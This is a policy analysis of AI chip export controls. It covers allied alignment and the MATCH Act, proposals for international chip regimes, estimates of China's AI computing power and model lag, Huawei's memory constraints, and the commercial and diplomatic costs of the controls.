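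The Dutch and Japanese controls were still weaker than the American ones. Wolf testified to the Senate in 2023 that the two countries had not restricted what their citizens could do to help advanced Chinese factories. A Dutch engineer could service a machine there in cases where an American would need a licence. Japan also did not adopt a presumption of denial, so its licence requirement could be much closer to a formality.

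Timing was another problem. The two governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. A group of states could prevent much of this early buying by announcing new controls only on the day they take effect everywhere.

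In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea, and Japanese companies legally avoided the requirement by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries. If members of a chip regime controlled only exports from their own territory, their companies could do the same with chips or equipment. Each member could address this by also controlling its companies' foreign subsidiaries, which would be less intrusive than the foreign direct product rule.

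The allies have since closed some of these gaps. Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in June 2025, and the EU added some advanced chips to its common list in 2025 and 2026. But the EU's updates cover goods, not named buyers.

### The MATCH Act

Some members of Congress want to close the remaining gaps with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones. If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to their companies' machines. According to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the act would affect ASML's immersion machines, an older type than EUV, and could also cover spare parts and maintenance for machines ASML has already delivered.

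A ban on new sales leaves existing Chinese factories running, but their machines need regular adjustment and replacement parts, so a ban on servicing would gradually reduce what the factories can produce.

ASML says the bill would speed up the development of Chinese equipment. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, since China accounts for about 20 per cent of its sales this year, which would be worth more than €6 billion at its 2025 revenue of over €30 billion. But ASML could still be right, because a Chinese factory that can't get Dutch machines has a strong reason to buy worse Chinese ones.

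On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He added that European controls work and there is no leakage, but the American complaint is mostly about sales that European law allows.

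IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Congress might delay the bill. Later that day, congressional negotiators released a defence bill that included it, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

The Dutch government could also point out that Washington is asking it to do more than Washington does itself. BIS has approved large sales of AI chips to China, and the US government collects a duty on them. The sponsors in Congress oppose many of those sales, but an ally has to deal with US policy as a whole.

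### A club against China or limits for everyone

States can use a chip regime to hold back a rival or to enforce limits that they accept themselves. CoCom, the Cold War export control group, held back the communist countries without restricting its members' own computers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), by contrast, nearly all of the 191 members have renounced nuclear weapons and accept inspections.

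The main proposals for a chip regime range between these two models:

| Proposal | Members | Who decides | Place of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS researchers, 2022 | A coalition broader than Wassenaar | Member governments | Target |
| Wolf and Weinstein, 2023 | The United States and close allies | Member governments | Target |
| Belfield, 2024 | Supplier states, then any state with approved AI rules | Supplier states, advised by an international agency | Can buy chips if it complies |
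| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | Potentially worldwide | A council under the G7, OECD or UN | Not settled |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | A US-China council | Joint leader |

Wolf and Weinstein want a new regime that works alongside Wassenaar, while Shivakumar and his colleagues expect one to replace it. Wolf and Weinstein's version would also deal with China's military-civil fusion and with technology used for human rights abuses. They propose ten standards for members' laws. Members would have the power to control unlisted goods, named companies and whole countries. They would also share declassified versions of secret evidence, remove needless barriers to trade with each other, and never use export controls for protectionism. The United States would have trouble meeting the standard on protectionism, because its November 2026 rule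 exempts American-owned data centres.

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety rules for the largest training runs and check whether each country enforced them. Only countries that did could import the most advanced chips, and a country that fell short could regain access by improving. China would therefore have a way to get these chips, which American controls didn't offer when Belfield was writing. Washington has since given Chinese buyers a way to get the H200, but they qualify by meeting volume limits and security conditions, not because their government regulates AI safety.

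Belfield thinks withholding chips would be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so nobody can stockpile enough. This is true for a developer trying to keep up with the leaders. But companies' requests to sell millions of older chips to China suggest that they remain very valuable to buyers who can't get new ones.

The United States itself might not meet the standards this proposal sets for customers. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the US reporting requirement for large training runs. A supplier state will struggle to present the regime as a safety measure if it demands strict AI rules from its customers but lacks them at home.

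Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a Global AI Oversight Council set the technical limits, classify buyers and update the lists, while national agencies issue the licences. They also suggest that the main chipmaking countries could form an alliance to cap total production, much as OPEC does with oil. They leave open whether the G7, the OECD or the UN should convene the council, but the choice affects which countries would take part. South Korea isn't in the G7, and the Netherlands takes part only through the EU. The OECD includes both but not China. The UN includes China, but Taiwan isn't a member of any of the three bodies, and China would probably object to its participation in a UN council.

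Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, including in the United States and China, and require inspectors to monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval and sales to anyone else a presumption of denial, which would give countries a reason to join.

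The United States and China would each have a veto on the draft agreement's council. Even sales of chipmaking equipment between members would need the council's consent, because a member could build a factory and then withdraw, and a factory lasts much longer than a chip. China could therefore block ASML from delivering a machine to TSMC, while neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan would initially have a vote. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT, but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

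Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. Any government that sees the controls as a way to stay ahead of China would not accept giving it a veto. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, said that the United States was a couple of years ahead and would not let China catch up. A regime with that purpose can work with five suppliers, but its members can't expect Chinese inspectors to help find smuggled chips. A regime meant to prevent dangerous training runs everywhere would need China's help, and the United States would also have to accept limits on its own companies.

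### Sovereignty, fairness and lost sales

Governments give up some independence in any shared regime, but they object much less when they have agreed to the rules. The supplier countries could make a fairly simple bargain in which each adopts the common list and issues its own licences, and the United States stops applying the foreign direct product rule to companies from countries that enforce the list. BIS already offers something similar for quantum computers and some other goods. The hard part would be getting Washington to promise not to add new controls on its own a year later.

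Recent American behaviour has made that promise harder to believe. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The order concerned models, but a government that depends on American permission for chips has the same reason to worry.

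Countries that make no chips have a different complaint, which is that limits on their purchases could make the lead of the United States and China permanent. Woodward and Rogoyski report that those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems. Belfield acknowledges that critics make the same objection to the NPT, because it divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not. He answers that the international agency should promote access to AI as well as restrict it, and that the rules should cover only the most advanced chips.

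A general promise of access would mean little unless it specified a number of chips. Guaranteeing 1,000 H100s to each of 100 poorer countries would take 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Hospitals, universities and government offices in those countries could then run models under their own control, though no country could train a leading model with its share. For many poor countries, money is a bigger barrier than export law. At $30,000 per chip, someone would still have to pay $3 billion, plus the cost of buildings and electricity.

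The five main suppliers are home to only about 7 per cent of the world's people, so their right to decide for the rest is open to question. Each can already refuse a sale for any reason, and a common rule with published criteria would at least give buyers something to appeal to, though any cartel could make the same argument. Belfield expected Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent losing access if they lacked strong AI rules. Instead, the United States negotiated separate deals with both countries, in which investment and diplomacy mattered as well as security. A regime could limit this kind of bargaining by giving importing countries votes on quotas and appeals, while the suppliers kept control of the technical list.

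Each supplier country also has a financial reason to keep selling when the others stop. Suppose toolmakers in each of three countries sell China $3 billion of similar equipment a year. If two of the countries ban the sales, toolmakers in the third could sell up to $9 billion a year. The gain from staying out grows as more countries join.

Members of earlier export control groups gave in to this temptation. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine secretly broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Shivakumar and colleagues at CSIS write that when China launched its Project 909 chipmaking programme in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it equipment before American officials had finished discussing their own companies' applications. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite research by Lewis and Goldstein suggesting that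 Wassenaar had no noticeable effect on weapon sales because they were too profitable.

For chips, a country's incentive to defect depends on the product. No other company can replace ASML as a supplier of EUV machines, so the Netherlands doesn't have to fear that a Japanese rival will win the orders it refuses. Etching tools and memory have several makers, so a single defector could do real damage. But a country whose company has a monopoly bears the whole loss of sales itself. The other members could share that loss, for example by buying more from the company or funding some of its research, and this would probably win more Dutch support than the MATCH Act.

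### China's position and the talks of autumn 2026

China opposes the American controls and can retaliate against countries that join them. Its ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, warned that China would not "just swallow" Dutch restrictions. According to CSIS, China has built its own export control system, with at least five economic security laws since 2020 and an equivalent of the Entity List since October 2024. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium, a metal used in some chips, so the suppliers depend on the country they would be restricting.

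Wolf and Weinstein accept that retaliation is a legitimate concern, but argue that countries can reduce the harm by acting together, as they did when China punished Lithuania for its ties with Taiwan. But Lithuania is an easy case, because only about 1 per cent of its exports went to China. South Korea sells China far more, including a large share of its memory chips, and would want firmer guarantees before taking the same risk.

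In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel and to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi had promoted cooperation on AI beforehand.

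According to China's account of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability" (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). They did not settle their dispute over chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved issues, and *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology.

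Each government could still put pressure on the other. China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures against the latest American restrictions, and the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The wider trade truce ran until 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing attributes the new controls to divisions within the American administration, and so has good reason to stay close to Trump.

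If Congress passes the defence bill with the AI OVERWATCH Act included, Trump could not offer China Blackwell-class chips until the act's ban ended. The two governments could still use their new channel to discuss accidents or dangerous models. But they could not agree to exchange better chips for Chinese limits on AI until Congress changed the law or the ban expired.

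## Have the American controls worked, and at what cost?

American officials have justified the chip controls in several ways since 2022, and each aim needs its own evidence:

| Aim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Fewer chips in China | The computing power Chinese companies own or rent, compared with what they would have bought freely |
| Slower Chinese AI models | How long Chinese developers take to match an American model, and whether that changes when the rules do |
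| Weaker military use | What the Chinese armed forces buy and run |
| A lasting American lead | Whether the gaps in computing power and in models persist for years |

A fair test of the controls would compare China today with a China that could buy any chip it wanted. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the available figures are much better evidence of how Chinese companies are doing than of why.

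### How much computing power does China have?

The most detailed public count of China's AI chips is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up the known sources, mostly through 2025. It converts the chips to H100 equivalents by comparing their 8-bit speed with the H100's.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
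| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Sales records support the figures for legal imports and Chinese chips fairly well. The other two come largely from simulations that draw a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, 200,000 times. The accuracy of the results depends on those ranges. News of one alleged smuggling scheme raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

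In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino instead estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need, and also got about 2.8 million. He acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's statement that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply for chips inside China.

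American companies have far more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and their share has fallen. The share of the five largest American cloud and internet companies rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, a figure Epoch AI derived from the power capacity of the company's data centres. That is roughly 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

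Nvidia's earlier sales help to estimate how much of this gap the controls caused. The company said in 2023 that China and the other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies had kept buying a fifth of the world's AI computing power, they would now have about 4 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what ChinaTalk's figures imply is in the country. This comparison probably overstates the controls' effect, because American companies have increased their spending so quickly that China's share would have fallen anyway.

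Counting by arithmetic speed also understates what China can do with the chips it has. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s there, which ChinaTalk counts as equivalent to 224,000 H100s. By memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, they are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

### Huawei and the memory shortage

Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the computing power that ChinaTalk counts from Chinese chips, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, the next largest supplier, has sold 470,000 much weaker chips, which together have the computing power of about 70,500 H100s.

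It is misleading to call all of these chips Chinese-made. In March 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei through intermediaries. A 910B has one such die and a 910C has two, so the chips in ChinaTalk's count need

600,000 + 2 × 650,000 = 1.9 million dies.

TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for that total. Some of them certainly failed in packaging, and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC made other dies, but the total shows little about what Chinese factories can make by themselves.

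High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now probably the tighter limit. It accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers. Huawei has relied mainly on its stockpile of Samsung memory. The memory maker CXMT was producing HBM comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016, and its planned next generation is three or four years behind its rivals.

Grunewald and Akula estimated in February that China would make enough HBM for 600,000 H100-class chips in 2026, which now looks too high. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping its own brand from an unnamed source. According to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*, Huawei asked potential customers for its Ascend 960DT in early December to find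 their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom design at a conference with twice as many data connections as the newest standard, but the design is still far from mass production.

The shortage has also raised prices. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), citing Reuters, puts the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. The card does roughly half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200, which Chinese buyers could reportedly get for $27,000. The Huawei card therefore costs almost three times as much for the same 8-bit speed. The controls are only partly responsible, since HBM was scarce worldwide in 2026.

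### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best Chinese and American models range from almost nothing to more than a year, largely because researchers measure it differently.

One way to measure China's lag is by how long its models take to match American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. On the same index, the best models with downloadable parameters, a group that Chinese companies now lead, have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026 (Epoch AI).

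The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. It used a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, then looked for the date when American models reached DeepSeek V4's ability. On CAISI's scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

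On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag appeared to be only two months. CAISI included tests that developers had never seen. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI's independent index shows a lag similar to the one CAISI found. In July, CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025.

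The gap looks much smaller when measured as a percentage difference in scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it had "closed almost completely", and Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent by October.

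A small gap between two high scores can mean a large difference in error rates. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, so DeepSeek V4 made two and a half times as many mistakes.

The answer also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it beat the leading American models in tests of website design, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as the end of the American lead. But Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 tests that Moonshot itself had published (scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026)). A week later, British and American government testers had Kimi K3 try to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI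 / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

By 8 December 2026, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind the leader, and that the gap in January was four points. The two figures aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between to give more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks. But the gap on the new version had also grown, from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Timing may explain some of that growth, since American companies had just released several models and the next large Chinese ones were late.

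### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Other companies have since reported specific delays.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with Moonshot's plans, that the company usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad. Kimi K3's successor would then come out in mid-2027 instead of early 2027. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, and the new American rule on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

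Chips were only part of the cause of Z.ai's delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and one source said this had partly delayed GLM-5.5. The American companies took those measures themselves, so that part of the delay was not a result of export controls.

Larger companies have also reported problems. In November Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

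The Moonshot reports also show that, contrary to a common assumption, Chinese companies can use rented chips abroad for large training runs. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites The Information's finding that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. ChinaTalk doubted that such runs were possible because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, so it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing if all the chips are in Johor.

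Most of these accounts come from anonymous sources, and a company that wants more chips has reason to emphasise the shortage. But it also has reason to reassure investors, and a public warning of slower growth hurts a listed company such as Alibaba.

Chinese developers have responded by getting more out of less computing power. Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 performs like models three or four times its size. DW reports that chip shortages pushed Chinese companies towards open models built on "good enough" technology. This worked well at first. In May CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. But by December GLM-5.4 cost about $5 per task on Artificial Analysis' index, while a higher-scoring OpenAI model cost about $1.

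### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies mostly chose Nvidia, even though their government wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, they had to buy Huawei's chips and adapt their software to them, which gave Huawei money and experience. Epoch AI finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least on paper. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes further gains for both companies. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the home market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

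Supporters reply that Beijing had chosen self-sufficiency long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and in 2015 its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* called for the country to make 70 per cent of its own chips within a decade. Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the AI chip rules.

Both sides are partly right. The Chinese government's intentions predate the controls, but Chinese companies' willingness to buy domestic AI chips mostly came after them. The controls on AI chips probably increased demand for Huawei's products. The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment limited Huawei's ability to meet that demand, which fits the rising prices and the request that customers bring their own HBM. A 90 per cent share of a market short of chips can still mean less computing power than a 40 per cent share of a well-supplied one.

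This argument also depends on the time period considered. If CXMT makes good HBM in large volumes by 2028, the controls will have guaranteed Huawei customers for several years just before it could supply them properly.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers usually measure a policy's effect by comparing people or companies it affects with similar ones it doesn't. The chip rules restricted every Chinese developer at once, so there are no unaffected Chinese developers to compare them with.

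Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three other economists compared American suppliers of Chinese companies targeted by US export controls with similar American firms. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent relative to the other firms' around the announcements, a combined loss of about $130 billion. The suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and cut ties with Chinese customers that the rules did not target. The economists found no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers at home or in allied countries. The study covers controls on many technologies, so it estimates what this type of control costs suppliers, but it does not test whether the AI chip rules slowed Chinese AI.

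The November 2026 rule may allow a better test. Some Chinese developers, such as Moonshot, relied heavily on chips abroad, while others mostly used chips in China. If the time between model releases grows more for the first group, the rule is the likely cause, because the American measures against distillation affect both groups. But the result would be rough, since there are perhaps ten companies and their releases are irregular.

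In the earlier years, too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of the controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips and memory before each rule took effect, which delayed its impact. More than half of ChinaTalk's total consists of smuggled or rented chips. Washington blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Better algorithms also reduced the computing power needed for any given result.

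A rough calculation suggests that the shortage of computing power could account for the whole lag in models. The United States has about 15 million H100 equivalents, 5.4 times ChinaTalk's figure for China. Suppose the largest training runs in each country differ by the same factor. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and Chinese developers' computing power stays flat, they need

log 5.4 ÷ log 6 ≈ 0.94 years,

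or about 11 months, to catch up with today's American models. If their computing power also grows fourfold each year, they need about six months. The measured lag of seven or eight months is between the two. But American companies would have outspent Chinese ones without any controls, so only part of the 5.4-fold difference is the controls' doing.

### Military use

Public evidence on whether the controls have worked is scarcest for their original aim, which was to limit the Chinese military's access to advanced chips. China's armed forces don't publish what computers they use, so most of what outsiders know comes from purchase notices.

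A CSET study of 24 Chinese military contracts from 2020 identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. In January 2024, Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies obtained Nvidia A100s after the 2022 ban. The quantities were tiny. For example, Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with military ties that was already on the Entity List, bought six A100s.

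A small number of smuggled chips may be enough for many military uses, because they involve running a trained model. Kimi K3, one of China's best models, is open-weight, so a military laboratory could download it without asking Moonshot, its developer. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Three servers with eight H100s apiece have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, so the laboratory could run it on 24 smuggled chips.

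Controls could still weaken China's armed forces indirectly by making the best Chinese models worse. The browser test is some evidence of this, since finding and exploiting software flaws has military uses. But Kimi K3 still completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. No public evidence shows that a lack of chips has delayed or weakened a Chinese weapon, exercise or cyber operation.

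### What the controls have cost companies and allies

Nvidia's losses are the easiest to count. It wrote off $4.5 billion on the H20 in early 2025, could not ship another $2.5 billion worth that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. In October 2025, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

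However, Nvidia doesn't lose income on every chip it can't sell to China. When factories are fully booked, as they were in 2026, it can sell most of those chips to other buyers. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had built it for China and few others wanted it. The more lasting damage may be in software. Nearly all AI developers once wrote programs for Nvidia's chips, but many in China now write them for Huawei's, and those programs could help Huawei sell abroad.

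Forecasts of lost sales can also be wrong. In October 2022 the American toolmaker Lam Research expected the new rules to cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. Chinese factories then bought so many older machines that China's share of Lam's revenue reached 42 per cent in the year to June 2024, higher than before the rules.

Caution about the rules can do more commercial harm than the rules themselves. After the November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, although American-owned buyers there remained exempt. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro told customers they could not deliver servers already on order, and that some data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 per cent, to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November,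 according to an index that The Business Times cites. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but one month's prices are weak evidence.

Friction with allies has made the controls less effective. Japan's objections helped keep CXMT off the Entity List, and AI Frontiers cites an analysis which found that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. The Dutch government and its European partners are now resisting the MATCH Act for similar commercial reasons.

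### Chinese retaliation and limits on buying

China has retaliated mainly through minerals. It began to require export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington announced its control on HBM, China banned sales of both, along with antimony, to the United States. The US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion a year, about a hundredth of one per cent of GDP. A single chipmaker could suffer a proportionally much larger loss.

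Rare earths give Beijing much more leverage, because car and weapons makers need them for magnets. After China introduced export licences in response to American tariffs, Ford ran short of magnets and closed a Chicago factory for a week in May 2025. That October, shortly after the Affiliates Rule, China announced a much broader system modelled on American law. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export goods in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Within weeks Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended the new system, so China's threat won it a concession on export controls.

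Beijing has also restricted purchases of American chips. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them. In September they told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and by November they had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. In early March 2026 Nvidia stopped making H200s for China while it waited for Beijing's approval. It announced a restart later that month, according to IFP.

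According to its accounts, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when Washington imposed the licence requirement, but only about $50 million between August and October 2025, when Washington was willing to license them. The shortage of American chips in China since mid-2025 is therefore partly due to Beijing's limits, not just the American controls.
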